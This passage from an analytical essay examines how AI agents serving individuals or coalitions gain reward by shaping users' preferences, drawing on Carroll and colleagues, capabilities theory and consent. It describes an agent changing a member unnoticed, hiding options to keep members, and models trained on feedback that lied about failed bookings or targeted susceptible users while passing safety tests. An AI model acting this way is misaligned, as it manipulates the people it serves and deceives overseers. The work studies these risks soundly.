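The agent takes a loss once when it changes a member and gains in every later period, so even a tiny gain per period eventually outweighs any fixed loss. If adapted Ines scored only 6.1, the agent would still gain by changing her over any horizon longer than 61 periods. If a period is one month, that is about five years, and Ines has been a member for ten.

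The right to leave can alter this calculation. Suppose that, with probability p, Ines notices what is happening and leaves during the period of change, after which the agent earns nothing from her. Changing her then earns 9(1 − p)(H − 1) on average. If p is a third or more, this is less than 6H for any horizon. If p is one in ten, changing her earns slightly more over as few as four periods, 24.3 against 24. An agent that can choose how to change her would therefore do best with a method she wouldn't notice.

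In this example, a horizon of three periods or fewer removes the incentive. But a short horizon doesn't always help, because some kinds of influence bring immediate gains. Clickbait gets more clicks today and erodes the user's trust later, so a system that optimises only one step ahead will favour it. Carroll and colleagues note that this was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons. They also sketch a recommender that stops using clickbait when its horizon lengthens and learns to make users addicted instead.

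The argument that the agent should change Ines because 9 is better than 6 depends on two controversial assumptions, that satisfaction adds up over time and that her scores before and after the change are on the same scale. Letting Ines at thirty-four score the change at minus 1,000 would not protect her, because her adapted self could give an equally extreme score to being left unchanged. Carroll and colleagues point out that the scores would keep getting more extreme indefinitely.

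### Eight objectives, none of them safe and useful everywhere

Developers could give the system an objective other than maximizing the sum of the scores a person gives at the time. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives, including that sum, and found that each can either lead to undesirable influence or make the system so cautious that it does little or nothing.

| Objective | Whose preferences count | How it can fail |
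|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Hers in each period, as she is then | It can pay to make her easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Hers at the end, applied to everything that came before | Her earlier objections count for nothing, so any change she ends up approving of is acceptable |
| Initial reward | Hers at the start, applied to everything that follows | It can hold her to wants she would have outgrown, make her miserable, and still change her |
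| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had in each period without the AI | It gives no credit for helping her develop better wants than that, and can still lead to harmful influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Hers in each period, provided that her wants develop just as they would have without the AI | Very few useful actions may satisfy the condition |
| Myopic reward | Hers now, looking only one step ahead | Influence that works at once can still pay, and the system plans badly |
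| Privileged reward | A single set that somebody has picked as correct | Somebody has to pick it, and pursuing it can lead her away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every set she could come to have, each of which must rate the result at least as highly as inaction | Inaction may be the only policy that passes |

An agent that goes only by a person's initial wants gains nothing from her later approval, but it can keep serving those wants after they have changed. Carroll and colleagues show this with a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. An AI that serves this ambition urges him to write until he becomes a poet and hates it. The AI keeps urging him because it counts only his initial preferences. Similarly, an agent that went only by what Ines wanted at thirty-four would keep her away from assigned work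 forever, even if she had tried it and sincerely found that it suited her.

ParetoUD (Pareto unambiguous desirability) was one of the paper's own proposals. If several policies pass the test in the table, it picks one for which no other passing policy would be better for some of her possible selves and worse for none. It would protect Ines from the change described above if, judged by her original wants, life as an adapted member would be worse than life with an inactive agent. But it could also stop the agent from teaching her a new skill if any person she might become would rather have been left alone. Kanwal and Tran expect it would often recommend inaction in practice. Carroll and colleagues accept that it is conservative, and suggest that if only inaction passes, developers should perhaps ask whether to build the system at all.

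### Retraining on the adapted member

Regularly retraining an agent to keep up with what people currently want works well when their wants have changed for reasons unrelated to the agent. But if the agent caused the change, retraining can lock it in.

Suppose the coalition's developers first learn Ines's preferences when she joins, and the agent then changes her because this earns it more reward over ten years. When they survey her again at forty-four, she says she likes assigned commissions and wants more of them, so they update the reward function to match. The new agent serves these wants and now has a reason to preserve them. If Ines began to miss choosing her own work, perhaps after a long visit to her sister, her satisfaction would drop, and the agent could restore it by steering her back.

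Carroll and colleagues make the same point with the example of Bob, who would hate to become a conspiracy theorist but would want more conspiracy theories if he were one. A system that learned Bob's preferences after his conversion would keep showing him such material, and asking him at that stage would only confirm that the system was doing what he wanted. If he recovered, the system would convert him again.

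Every step of this process can look like respect for the member. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the term "preference laundering" for cases where a system's own objectives become part of what its users want, so the system seems to serve their wishes while shaping them.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes legitimate changes, which an AI should follow when developers update it, from changes it might do better to ignore. It argues that telling them apart requires understanding what caused them. A satisfaction survey doesn't reveal those causes, since learning and resignation can produce the same answers.

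### What a merger adds

The argument so far applies to any agent that acts on someone's behalf. Carroll and colleagues think their model could easily extend to a collective whose combined preferences change, but their examples have one person each. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) studies whole populations and examines how the strength of alignment interacts with social ties and differences among people. Neither work deals with a merged agent. The invented example below suggests that a merger would create an additional reason to change people.

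Imagine that a coalition of two members needs one policy on how much of their work the agent assigns, from 0 for none to 10 for all of it. Ines wants 0 and the other member wants 10. Each member's loss is the square of the distance between the policy and what she wants, so a big departure hurts much more than a small one. For a policy x, the total loss is

x² + (x − 10)².

The best compromise is 5, which gives each member a loss of 25, or 50 in total. Now suppose the agent can move Ines's ideal from 0 to 2. The best compromise becomes 6, and the measured loss falls to (6 − 2)² + (6 − 10)² = 32, or 16 each, so the agent records a large improvement for both members. By their original wants, however, the loss is 6² + (6 − 10)² = 52, slightly more than before. Ines's share has risen from 25 to 36, while the other member's has fallen from 25 to 16.

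| | Policy | Loss by current wants | Loss by original wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines wants 0 | 5 | 50 | 50 |
| The agent has moved her to 2 | 6 | 32 | 52 |
| The agent has moved both members to 5 | 5 | 0 | 50 |

With two equally weighted members whose ideals are a distance d apart, the smallest possible loss is d²/2. The agent can therefore reduce the loss just by making the members' ideals more alike. An agent with one principal lacks this reason to change her, because it has no one else's wants to reconcile with hers. In a larger coalition with the same kind of loss, the agent gains most from changing the members whose ideals are furthest from the compromise, who also have the strongest reason to leave.

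A merged agent has this incentive only on matters where its members need a common policy. If Ines and the other member could each have their own arrangement, the loss would be zero without changing anybody. People who live or work together tend to become more alike, often for good reasons, such as hearing each other's arguments. But the measured loss falls by the same amount whether Ines moved to 2 because the other member convinced her or because she stopped hearing about anyone who chooses their own work.

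### What AI systems have learned from users' approval

Nobody has tested Theorem 1 on real people over several years. There is better evidence for the related claim that systems trained on approval learn to get it in ways that are bad for users.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by language models. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket but the booking tool failed. Users tended to give bad ratings when they heard about the error, so the model learned to claim that the booking had worked, or to discourage the user from travelling by asking about the weather in New York. In a therapy-like setting, it learned to encourage drug use, theft or violence in users who wanted encouragement.

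When only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful advice, the model learned to identify those users from cues about their character and encourage them, while treating everyone else properly. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original. If a merged agent behaved like this, neither the average member's experience nor a spot check of ordinary members would reveal how it treated the few susceptible ones.

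The safeguards sometimes made things worse. Adding safety examples, even when they made up three quarters of the training data, had little effect on the harmful advice but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the lies about bookings, but the trained model learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to detect.

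The experiment has limits. The researchers designed some of the simulated users to reward bad advice, and the conversations lasted only one or two turns. When they tried up to ten turns, training became unstable and they saw no significant increase in harm. So the model learned to exploit weaknesses that users already had, but did not learn to change what they want over a long period. Williams and colleagues expect manipulation to become more effective as long-horizon training methods improve.

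El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Misleading or harmful content increased in nine of ten comparisons, even though the models were instructed to be truthful. The largest increase, 188.6%, was in disinformation on social media, which rose from 1.66% to 4.79% of one model's posts. The same training reduced the other model's rate from 7.78% to 5.53%. When real people compared one trained model's product descriptions with the original model's, they preferred the trained model's in 520 of 925 cases. Its rate of misrepresentation had risen only from 2.28% to 2.60%, so most of its advantage probably didn't come from deception.

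A similar problem has occurred in ChatGPT, which has hundreds of millions of users. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), this and other changes weakened the reward that had been keeping flattery in check. The new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. People in a trial had liked it, and OpenAI released it even though some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. The company began to withdraw the update three days later.

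OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and says the company will weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That should discourage flattery that people come to regret. But in Carroll and colleagues' model, a longer horizon can also make it worthwhile for an agent to change people so that they don't regret the flattery.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could give a user false beliefs, replace her values with the AI's judgments, or lead her to act against her values. The most common severe problem, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, users gave more approval than average to those with a moderate or severe risk of any of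 the three. A model trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless replies also sometimes preferred the riskier ones.

Some users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had written and regretted it at once, some of them saying "It wasn't me." Sharma and colleagues found no case in which a user's values had demonstrably shifted, but their method could detect a shift only if the user noticed it and mentioned it in the same conversation. Ines would not have done so, since she thinks she was wrong at thirty-four. Sharma and colleagues also allow that the high ratings may reflect a wish to let somebody else decide, in which case approval would be a less misleading guide than it seems.

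### Would a loyal agent do this?

A natural reply is that these systems are all badly designed, and that a loyal agent would protect its principal's ability to think through what she wants, just as a good lawyer doesn't try to turn a difficult client into an easy one. This seems right about loyalty, and it is consistent with Theorem 1, which concerns agents that maximise satisfaction. But developers would have to train the agent to be loyal, and they couldn't rely on its explanations to tell whether they had succeeded. When Williams and colleagues had their model write out its reasoning, that reasoning almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

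A loyal agent's objective would have to exclude any satisfaction the agent gains by changing its principal. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes evaluating each action as though the person's preferences would develop just as they would have after some default action. For Ines, the agent would have to judge assigned commissions by the wants she would have had anyway. It would no longer score 9 for serving her adapted self, so it would have no reason to spend a period changing her.

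This removes the incentive to change Ines's wants, but an agent that assigned her commissions purely for efficiency could still change them as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that their method is safe only where side effects are unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly robust to such side effects, because people can think critically and hear from many sides. Ines hears mostly from one side, so this is less reassuring in her case. The method is also hard to apply to effects that take more than one step. Experiments generally can't show how much of an action's benefit came through changed preferences in these cases, so the agent would need a reliable causal model of how Ines's wants develop.

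Kanwal and Tran propose several constraints on the pursuit of satisfaction. They would limit how far and how fast the system may move a person from her influence baseline. The system must not create too much conflict between her immediate wants and her deeper values, or make the factual beliefs behind her preferences less accurate. She must be able to endorse the result when she looks back. When the system is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open. They present this as a sketch, and leave the choice of baseline and the size of each limit for later work.

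Two of these constraints would protect Ines less than they appear to. Kanwal and Tran judge endorsement by a person's final preferences, and at forty-four Ines endorses everything. The rule about accuracy would allow the slanted review described earlier, which kept some members who would have been better off leaving. A member who is initially 70% sure that she should leave has an expected squared error of 0.21 (0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7²). After the verdict, this falls to 0.15, because she is 50% sure in six cases out of ten and certain in the rest. Her beliefs become more accurate on average, even though the agent designed the review to keep her. To exclude such a review, a rule would have to compare what the agent told her with everything it could have told her, which would have reduced the error to zero.

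Keeping options open comes closest to protecting deliberation. An agent with this aim would make sure Ines heard about the shared workshop, met restorers who weren't members and quoted her own prices now and then. Some of this would annoy her, and the news about the workshop might make her restless, so the agent would have to value her deliberation for its own sake.

It would also need to consider how Ines wants to change. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, distinguish preferences about what one's preferences should be from preferences about how they form. Ines might be happy to come round to assigned work by trying it for a year, or by losing an argument with another member, but not because the agent had chosen her reading for that purpose. The model of Carroll and colleagues can't express this directly, because its reward functions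 score what happens and not how one set of wants changes into another, though they suggest adding this.

A merged agent would have to do all this for every member, including those whose dissent makes agreement harder to reach. In the two-member example, if the only reason for choosing the policy of 6 was a change in Ines that she had never agreed to, the agent would have to record that policy as a loss of 52 instead of 32. It would then have kept the policy at 5.

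## What the capabilities approach says about contented members

Most objectives that developers might give a merged agent measure how well a member's life is going by some set of her wants, but differ in which wants they count. Another approach, used by economists and philosophers who study poverty, is to look at what she is able to do and be. The economist Amartya Sen introduced this capabilities approach, and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed it into an account of what governments owe their citizens. Both had to decide how much weight to give a person's claim that she is content, though neither was writing about AI.

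### What a person can do and be

A functioning is something a person does or is, such as being well fed, voting or running a workshop. A capability is a person's real opportunity to do or be something, whether or not she takes it. Someone who has a legal right to attend school but has no school within fifty miles lacks the capability to get an education. At forty-four, Ines has her commissions assigned to her, so she no longer has the functioning of choosing her own work, but it is less clear whether she still has the capability.

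Sen objected to measuring well-being by satisfaction because people in terrible circumstances often learn to be satisfied with very little. Ingrid Robeyns quotes him in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* as saying that what seems feasible affects "what we dare to desire and what we are pained not to get". *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015) retells one of his examples, which uses Indian health data from 1944, after the Bengal famine. Only 2.5% of widows described their health as ill or indifferent, compared with 48.5% of widowers. The widows had more malnutrition and related illness, but a health service that relied on complaints would have treated the widowers first.

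These figures show what people said about their health, not what they wanted, so the widows may just have had a stricter idea of what counts as illness. Even so, their answers were a poor guide to who needed a doctor, so this hardly affects Sen's point.

A merged agent could make the same mistake. Suppose it gives its limited number of good commissions to the members who would most mind missing out. Members who have stopped minding will get the fewest, and if this lowers their hopes further, they will get fewer still. The agent's satisfaction figures would look good throughout.

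### Nussbaum's list

Sen declined to draw up a fixed list of the capabilities that matter. Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, defends one as a basis for political principles. Her list has ten headings: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation with other people; living with other species; play; and control over one's political and material environment. She acknowledges that it includes many things women have not wanted for themselves.

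Nussbaum thought that Elster, who judged a want by how it formed, needed "a substantive theory of justice and central goods". People give up childhood dreams of being the world's best opera singer or basketball player, often without noticing, because they can't achieve them. Nussbaum thought this was often good. She also discussed educational videos that SEWA, an organisation of self-employed women, made to show women more of their options. If the videos had taught women to hide in the house all day, she argued, nobody would say they had corrected anyone's preferences. People approve of the videos because they already think self-respect and earning one's own money are good.

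Nussbaum judges the life a person accepts, while Elster judges how her preference for it formed, so they could disagree about the same member. If a member resigned herself to a coalition without noticing, but it gives her everything on Nussbaum's list, Elster would worry about her and Nussbaum would not. If she calmly decided to join a coalition that keeps her hungry and obedient, Nussbaum would worry and Elster might not. Nussbaum's approach is also easier for an outsider to apply, because Ines's sister can't watch Ines's wants change, but she can find out whether Ines is healthy, whom she sees and whether she controls any money.

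### Fasting and starving

Sen compared a person who fasts with a person who starves. Both go without food and may be equally undernourished, but only the person who fasts could choose to eat. Someone who measured only their nourishment would miss this difference.

Ines and a member of a coalition that forbids exit might also lead identical lives, with the same friends and the same assigned commissions. If Ines could leave, she is choosing to stay, as a person who fasts chooses not to eat, while the other member has no choice. Ines's right to leave therefore improves her situation even if she never uses it.

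But Ines is like the person who fasts only if she has a life outside the coalition that she could actually lead, not just permission to leave. The exit terms would give her money and an agent, but not customers or any skills she has lost.

The hidden workshop is a harder problem. A woman may go hungry next to a full larder because the people she trusts have let her think it is empty. Nothing prevents her from opening the door, but she isn't fasting, because she hasn't chosen to go without food. Ines is in a similar position with the three restorers two streets away. Robeyns warns that when a person has a capability but believes that she doesn't, or that she shouldn't use it, capability theorists who want to respect her choices may mistake her inaction for a choice.

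Capability theorists could reply that an opportunity isn't real if the person has no way of hearing about it. This seems right, so a merged agent could take away a capability by curating what a member hears, without closing off any option. How much it takes away depends on how easily the member could find out for herself. If Ines could discover the workshop by asking around for an afternoon, she still has the capability, but she probably lacks it if all her enquiries go through the merged agent.

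*What are Adaptive Preferences?* offers a test that combines Nussbaum's concern with content and Elster's concern with process. It compares someone who joins a religious order and gives up material comforts with a woman in a patriarchal society who is content to have as little. The first person had other options, knew more and was under no outside pressure. Under the test, a person's rejection of an important opportunity is reliable, for purposes of justice, only if she had that opportunity when she formed the preference, though she doesn't have to value it. This avoids a circularity in Nussbaum's method, in which people with reliable preferences help decide which capabilities belong on her list, but only people who value those capabilities count as reliable.

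Ines does fairly well on this test. She chose her own commissions until she was thirty-four, so she has experienced what she now rejects. But it also matters when she came to prefer assigned work. She passes if this happened at thirty-six, when her old customers would still have taken her back, but probably fails if it happened at forty-two, when she had lost those customers and the workshop was hidden from her.

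### A member who lacks only a prospect of leaving

The approach is harder to apply to someone who is doing well. Adela joined the coalition at twenty. She is healthy, rich and highly educated, she works on problems that interest her, and she is happy. She has the same right to leave as Ines, but she doesn't see leaving as a real possibility.

This could mean that Adela couldn't make a life outside, perhaps because everyone in her profession now finds work through merged agents. It could also mean that she could leave but hasn't thought about it in years, just as most people rarely think about emigrating. Which of Nussbaum's capabilities she lacks depends partly on which is true.

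| Capability on Nussbaum's list | Does Adela have it? |
|---|---|
| Life, bodily health, bodily integrity | Yes |
| Senses, imagination and thought | Largely, though the merged agent chooses most of what she reads |
| Emotions, other species, play | Yes |
| Affiliation | Yes, though she might lose most of her friends if she left |
| Practical reason, which includes reflecting critically on how to live | Doubtful if she can't get the information she would need |
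| Control over her political and material environment | Yes as a citizen, but doubtful within the coalition if she couldn't live outside it |

The list doesn't mention a right to leave an association. If Adela couldn't make a life outside the coalition, she would most plausibly lack control over her environment, because she would have to accept whatever terms the coalition offered. Her wealth would not help much if she could use it only as a member.

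If leaving doesn't occur to Adela, she might instead lack practical reason. Nussbaum wrote that her notion of practical reason emphasizes critical thought more than many people's lives do. But a capability is an opportunity, so Adela may be able to think about leaving even if she doesn't. Plenty of people never seriously consider leaving their town, religion or marriage, and it would be strange to call them all deprived. Unlike most of them, Adela would depend on a single agent for most of what she needed to think the question through, and the agent might prefer her to stay. This may well be a deprivation, but nothing in Adela's life looks wrong, so a critic would have to examine the agent to show it.

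In principle, the critique can therefore apply without visible deprivation. *Conceptualizing Adaptive Preferences Respectfully* (Terlazzo 2016) proposes an account of autonomy that sets requirements for the options a person has, not for the one she prefers. On an account like this, Adela could be rich and happy and still have too few options. The philosopher Alison Jaggar criticized Nussbaum for paying too little attention to unequal power, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Ethics*. Power is also the greatest inequality between Adela and an agent that manages her money, work and reading.

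In practice, most of the evidence comes from visible deprivation. Whatever the widows said, a doctor could have examined them and found that they were malnourished. Robeyns also cites a study by Tania Burchardt of British sixteen-year-olds who were all able to stay in full-time education. Their past deprivation strongly influenced whether they did, which suggests that some had adapted their aspirations to their circumstances. Burchardt could detect this because the teenagers came from different backgrounds. A coalition may offer no such contrast if one agent curates what every member sees. Even in research on poverty, David Clark, whom Robeyns cites too, found only limited support for the claim that people adapt.

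### What contentment shows about entitlements

Even if Adela is right about her own life, her contentment may be a bad guide to what the coalition owes its members. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* distinguishes preferences that mislead us about a person's interests from preferences that mislead us about what people are entitled to. A widow may prefer to go hungry so that her children can eat, because she cares more about them than about herself or because they will look after her later. She could be right about her interests in a bad situation, but her preference is no reason to give widows less food or medical care.

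The fox is in the opposite position. He would be better off if he still wanted the grapes and could reach them, but nobody owes him any. Begon (2020) draws the same distinction in *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*. Begon holds that both kinds of preference lack autonomy, but only those that misrepresent a person's interests are irrational.

If the coalition asked its members whether to stop paying for exits, members like Adela might vote to save the money, and they might be right that they will never need to leave. But their votes would be weak evidence of what a member who does need to leave is entitled to. This is also a reply to the earlier suggestion that an agent might abolish the right to leave because people are happier without it. Nobody owes Ines a place in a shared workshop, but a working exit is a much better candidate for something every member is owed.

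### Khader on flourishing and deliberation

The philosopher Serene Khader developed the approach in a 2011 book about oppressed women and the institutions that try to help them. She agreed with Nussbaum that Elster's account leaves out too much, but identified suspect preferences by a modest standard that people in different cultures could more easily share. On her definition, which Robeyns quotes, a preference is adaptive if it is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing, she formed it in conditions that were bad for that flourishing, and we don't think she would have formed it in good ones.

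Ines's wish to stay probably doesn't meet the first condition. She is healthy, has friends and enjoys her work, so it is hard to argue that membership is inconsistent with basic flourishing. The case against Adela's wish is weaker still. On Khader's account, both should probably be left alone, even if the agent spent ten years producing their contentment.

Someone who finds this too lenient could include control over the direction of one's life in basic flourishing, and Adela's preference might then count as adaptive. But Khader kept her standard basic because cultures agree more about basic flourishing, while people disagree a great deal about how much independence a good life requires. If Adela's comfortable membership failed a stricter standard, many monasteries and close families might fail it too.

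Khader's method may be more useful here than her definition. *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, describes the method as "deliberative perfectionist", meaning that institutions should have a view about what flourishing involves but should work with the people concerned and not deny their agency. Someone who suspects that a group's preferences are adaptive first talks with its members to understand how those preferences affect their flourishing. If the suspicion holds up, that person and the members look for a strategy for change together.

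Khader also identified mistakes that outsiders tend to make, and Ines's sister could make all of them. She might think Ines stays out of resignation when the real obstacle is that Ines has no customers. She might overlook that Ines gave up choosing her commissions in exchange for help with everything else, and may still think it a good trade. Or she might fail to recognise a good life because it is unlike her own, and regard what Ines considers company as dependence.

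A coalition would need to decide who leads these conversations. The merged agent knows the members best, but it has chosen much of what they know and may gain from their staying. If it led the discussion, it could follow every step of Khader's method and still mention only the options it wanted members to consider. An independent adviser would be better, though she would need information about life outside the coalition that had not come through the agent.

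### Is there anything wrong with adapting?

Some philosophers doubt that adaptation is a problem. Donald Bruckner argued that an adaptive preference is rational if the person would endorse it after examining it. How she acquired it matters less than whether she could autonomously keep it. Breakey's *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* supports this with the example of Amy, whose parents forced her to practise tennis as a child, hoping to make a fortune from her talent. As an adult she loves the game, and taking it away would harm her, however badly her parents behaved.

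Breakey also defends what he calls Hellenistic adaptation, after the Stoics and Epicureans, in which a person stops wanting something because she is unlikely to get it and would be happier without the desire. This spares her disappointment and wasted time and effort. The change needn't be deliberate. Breakey distinguishes it from the fox's mistake of concluding that the grapes were bad, and from resignation, in which a person stops believing that her wishes matter.

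This is a good defence of Ines in some respects. She couldn't be a member and choose her own commissions, and she is probably happier now that she has stopped wanting both. She also seems to pass Bruckner's test, since she has seen her old note and still wants to stay.

But adapting is wise only if the person is right about what she can't have. Ines didn't know about the workshop, so losing interest in that kind of work may have been sensible given what she knew. The merged agent could get her to give up a good option by giving her sensible reasons to stop wanting it. Reflection would help her only if she also learned what she was missing. No one could pass a test that required knowing everything about every alternative, but it seems fair to require that she know about the workshop.

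Adela has less to learn, so Bruckner's defence is stronger for her. If an independent adviser described several good lives outside and she still preferred her own, it would be hard to say what was wrong with her preference. Breakey suggests that people who feel powerless over most of their lives tend to become helpless and unhappy instead of adapting, which may mean that some control is a need and not just a want. Adela shows no sign of helplessness or unhappiness, which also counts in her favour. She may have all the control she needs, or she may never have tried to do anything the coalition would prevent.

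Dorsey (2018), in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, argues that if typical adaptive preferences are problematic, it can't be because they are adaptive. His argument has some force in a coalition. Suppose Ines came to like assigned work because she had no alternative, while another member has liked it since childhood. If assigned work is bad for people, it could be bad for both of them. If it isn't, adapting to it doesn't obviously make it bad for Ines.

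*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* replies that some of these preferences do involve a characteristic error, in which a person changes the meaning of the reasons behind her preference. Ines might be an example. Suppose she used to value independence in the sense of choosing her own work, and now says she stays because membership gives her independence, meaning freedom from worrying about money. She would be using the same word for a different reason, and might not notice that she had dropped the old one.

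Capability theorists can accept much of Dorsey's argument without giving up their view of the widows. Malnutrition is bad for a person whether or not she has adapted to it, and adaptation only explains why she doesn't complain. The argument is a bigger problem in Adela's case. If she lacks no central capability, her critics are left objecting to how her preference formed, and Dorsey denies that adaptation can make a preference objectionable. They would have to object to something else, such as the agent's conduct or her inability to leave.

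Another reply to the approach is that some apparently contented people haven't adapted. *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?* (2017) argues that critics of preference-based measures have misunderstood what a preference is. A poor woman may put up with her life because it is the best one available, and still prefer a better one that nobody offers her. A theory that measures how well off people are by their preferences can then explain why she is badly off. This would describe Ines if she would take a place in the workshop as soon as she heard of it, but it is unlikely to describe Adela, who would probably turn it down.

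### Doubting people who say they are happy

The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes has objected to the capabilities approach on behalf of physically disabled people, many of whom say they are happy and value their disabled lives. Barnes argued that if capability theorists regard disability as the absence of basic goods, they must dismiss such statements as adaptive. Marsh's *What's Wrong with "You Say You're Happy, but ... " Reasoning?* (2019) discusses her further charge that dismissing them this way often amounts to testimonial injustice, Miranda Fricker's term for giving people less credit because of prejudice against their group. Barnes noted that people have often been wrong about how well women and minorities were doing, which is a reason for caution now.

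*What are Adaptive Preferences?* replies that deaf and blind people use their senses in different ways and often have the central capabilities. When they lack one, it is frequently because of how other people have organised society. Someone judging a coalition should likewise ask whether its members have the capability in an unfamiliar form. Ines might direct her working life by telling the agent what she wants to learn, even though she doesn't choose each commission.

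Barnes's defence doesn't fully apply to members, though. She counted disability as part of who a person is, and distinguished such features from outside influences such as social wrongs. She allowed that preferences due to outside influences may be suspect, which is how she explained doubts about a kidnap victim who becomes attached to the kidnapper. A merged agent's curation is an outside influence, so Barnes could consistently trust disabled people's accounts of their lives and still have doubts about Ines's account of hers, at least if the curation wronged her.

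Marsh adds that people can judge whether they like their lives better than they can judge whether they would have liked other lives less. He is confident that he is happier as a philosopher in Minnesota than he would have been as a lawyer in Australia, but admits that he probably doesn't know this. Ines has better evidence than most people because she has lived both inside and outside the coalition. Still, her experience of life outside is ten years old, and she has never shared a workshop. Adela has hardly any adult experience of life outside. We should believe her when she says that she is happy, but not necessarily that she would be less happy anywhere else.

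The same doubt applies to outsiders. Marsh argues that if ordinary psychological processes make disabled people's reports unreliable, they also cast doubt on everyone else's, because everyone adapts. Ines's sister has had ten years to get used to living without an agent that arranges her work and friendships, and she may not notice what she lacks. If she doubts Ines's contentment only because people adapt, she should doubt her own too. To doubt Ines's contentment more than her own, she needs a reason specific to Ines, such as evidence of what the agent left out.

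Blanket judgments about members would be unjustified for a similar reason. Stramondo (2021), in *Bioethics, Adaptive Preferences, and Judging the Quality of a Life with Disability*, argues that neither of the two most common accounts of adaptive preferences supports general claims that disabled people's assessments of their lives are distorted. One account is about autonomy and the other about well-being, and the members of a coalition of twenty thousand people could differ greatly in both.

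Adela's wealth weakens one part of Barnes's objection, the charge of injustice, since rich and educated people don't usually have trouble getting others to believe them. But it strengthens the other part, the case for taking her word, because she has no hunger or illness that would be a reason to doubt it.

### The charge of paternalism

All these theorists risk telling other people what they ought to want. Nussbaum's main reply is that the political goal is capability rather than functioning. A government should make sure people can eat, but it shouldn't stop them from fasting. By the same reasoning, a coalition could tell Ines about the workshop, help her keep her skills and make sure leaving remained practical, without pushing her to go. She could use none of this and remain a member.

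Offering opportunities isn't entirely neutral, however. Keeping exit practical would cost money that members might prefer to spend on something else. Regular news about life outside could also make some of them restless, including a few who would have been happier without it. Somebody has to decide that the opportunity justifies placing these burdens on people who haven't asked for it.

Such a decision is easier to defend when it protects someone from hunger or violence. Adela faces neither, and she has the education and money to seek advice. The charge of paternalism is therefore stronger in her case, especially if anyone proposes to change her wants or press her to leave. Offering her information and a practical way to leave is much easier to justify, because it does her little harm if she is right to be content. It would also help members who are less well off, and Adela too if the coalition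 later treated her badly.

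## Whether consent based on shaped preferences is valid

A coalition could give Ines a good life by Nussbaum's list and still wrong her. The merged agent manages her money and assigns her work, and it may do so only because she agrees. If it helped produce her wish to stay, her agreement may not give it the permission it seems to.

### Two values behind consent

Enoch thinks everyone should accept two claims, that consent matters a great deal and that it is sometimes suspect. He quotes the legal philosopher Heidi Hurd, who wrote that consent can turn "a trespass into a dinner party". But someone who hands her wallet to an armed robber hasn't made him its owner, however eagerly she does it. Enoch thinks John Stuart Mill neglected the second claim. Mill condemned polygamy among Mormons but held that the state should not forcibly stop it, because the women entered into it voluntarily. Enoch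 leaves open whether Mill was right about the state, but faults him for taking the women's agreement to settle the matter without asking how they had come to want such marriages.

According to Enoch, consent matters because autonomy does. People couldn't shape their own lives if their agreement made no difference to what others may do with their bodies and property. He distinguishes two values within autonomy. Sovereignty is having the last word on a matter that concerns oneself, and nonalienation is living by one's own commitments. The two values usually go together, but an agent could serve one at the expense of the other. If Ines had resolved not to work on Sundays but kept working on them anyway, an agent that locked her workshop every Sunday would bring her life closer to her commitments while taking the last word away from her.

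Ines's sovereignty in the coalition looks intact, since she can leave on thirty days' notice and nobody will overrule her. Enoch thinks people keep their sovereignty when they act on adaptive preferences, because they still make the decision. If her consent is defective, the defect concerns nonalienation, or whether her wish to stay is really hers.

*How nudging upsets autonomy* (2024), a later paper that uses the same distinction, argues that a nudge may violate neither value and still cut the connection between them. A nudge steers people by changing how options appear to them, without forbidding any. On this view, full autonomy is like other achievements. An archer may shoot and hit the target, but the hit isn't her achievement if it happened only because a friend moved the target. Similarly, Ines might have the last word and lead a life that suits her deepest commitments, while the match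 between them is mostly the agent's doing because it picked the options she chose from. That would be a loss even in a coalition that served her perfectly, though it seems a much smaller one than living by wants that aren't hers.

### What exactly did she agree to?

Asking what Ines has consented to resolves some of the difficulty. Enoch points out that people usually consent to one thing rather than another. Suppose the teenager in his example, who gives up music for philosophy, still prefers music but someone has wrongly shut her out of it. By enrolling in philosophy, she agrees to study it rather than law. She doesn't thereby agree to lose her musical career, so whoever took it from her couldn't use her enrolment as an excuse.

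Ines compares membership only with lonely work outside. If she picks membership, she permits the agent to run her affairs rather than leave her to that life, but not to hide the shared workshop from her. So even if her consent to membership is valid, the agent needs separate permission to choose which options she sees.

The coalition could answer that she consented to the agent leaving things out. She joined partly so that an agent would read the forty dull messages and bring her the one that mattered, and it can't do this without omitting things. This is a fair point about most of what the agent omits. But if the terms mentioned only dropping what she wouldn't care about, she has not agreed to let the agent drop whatever might make her leave.

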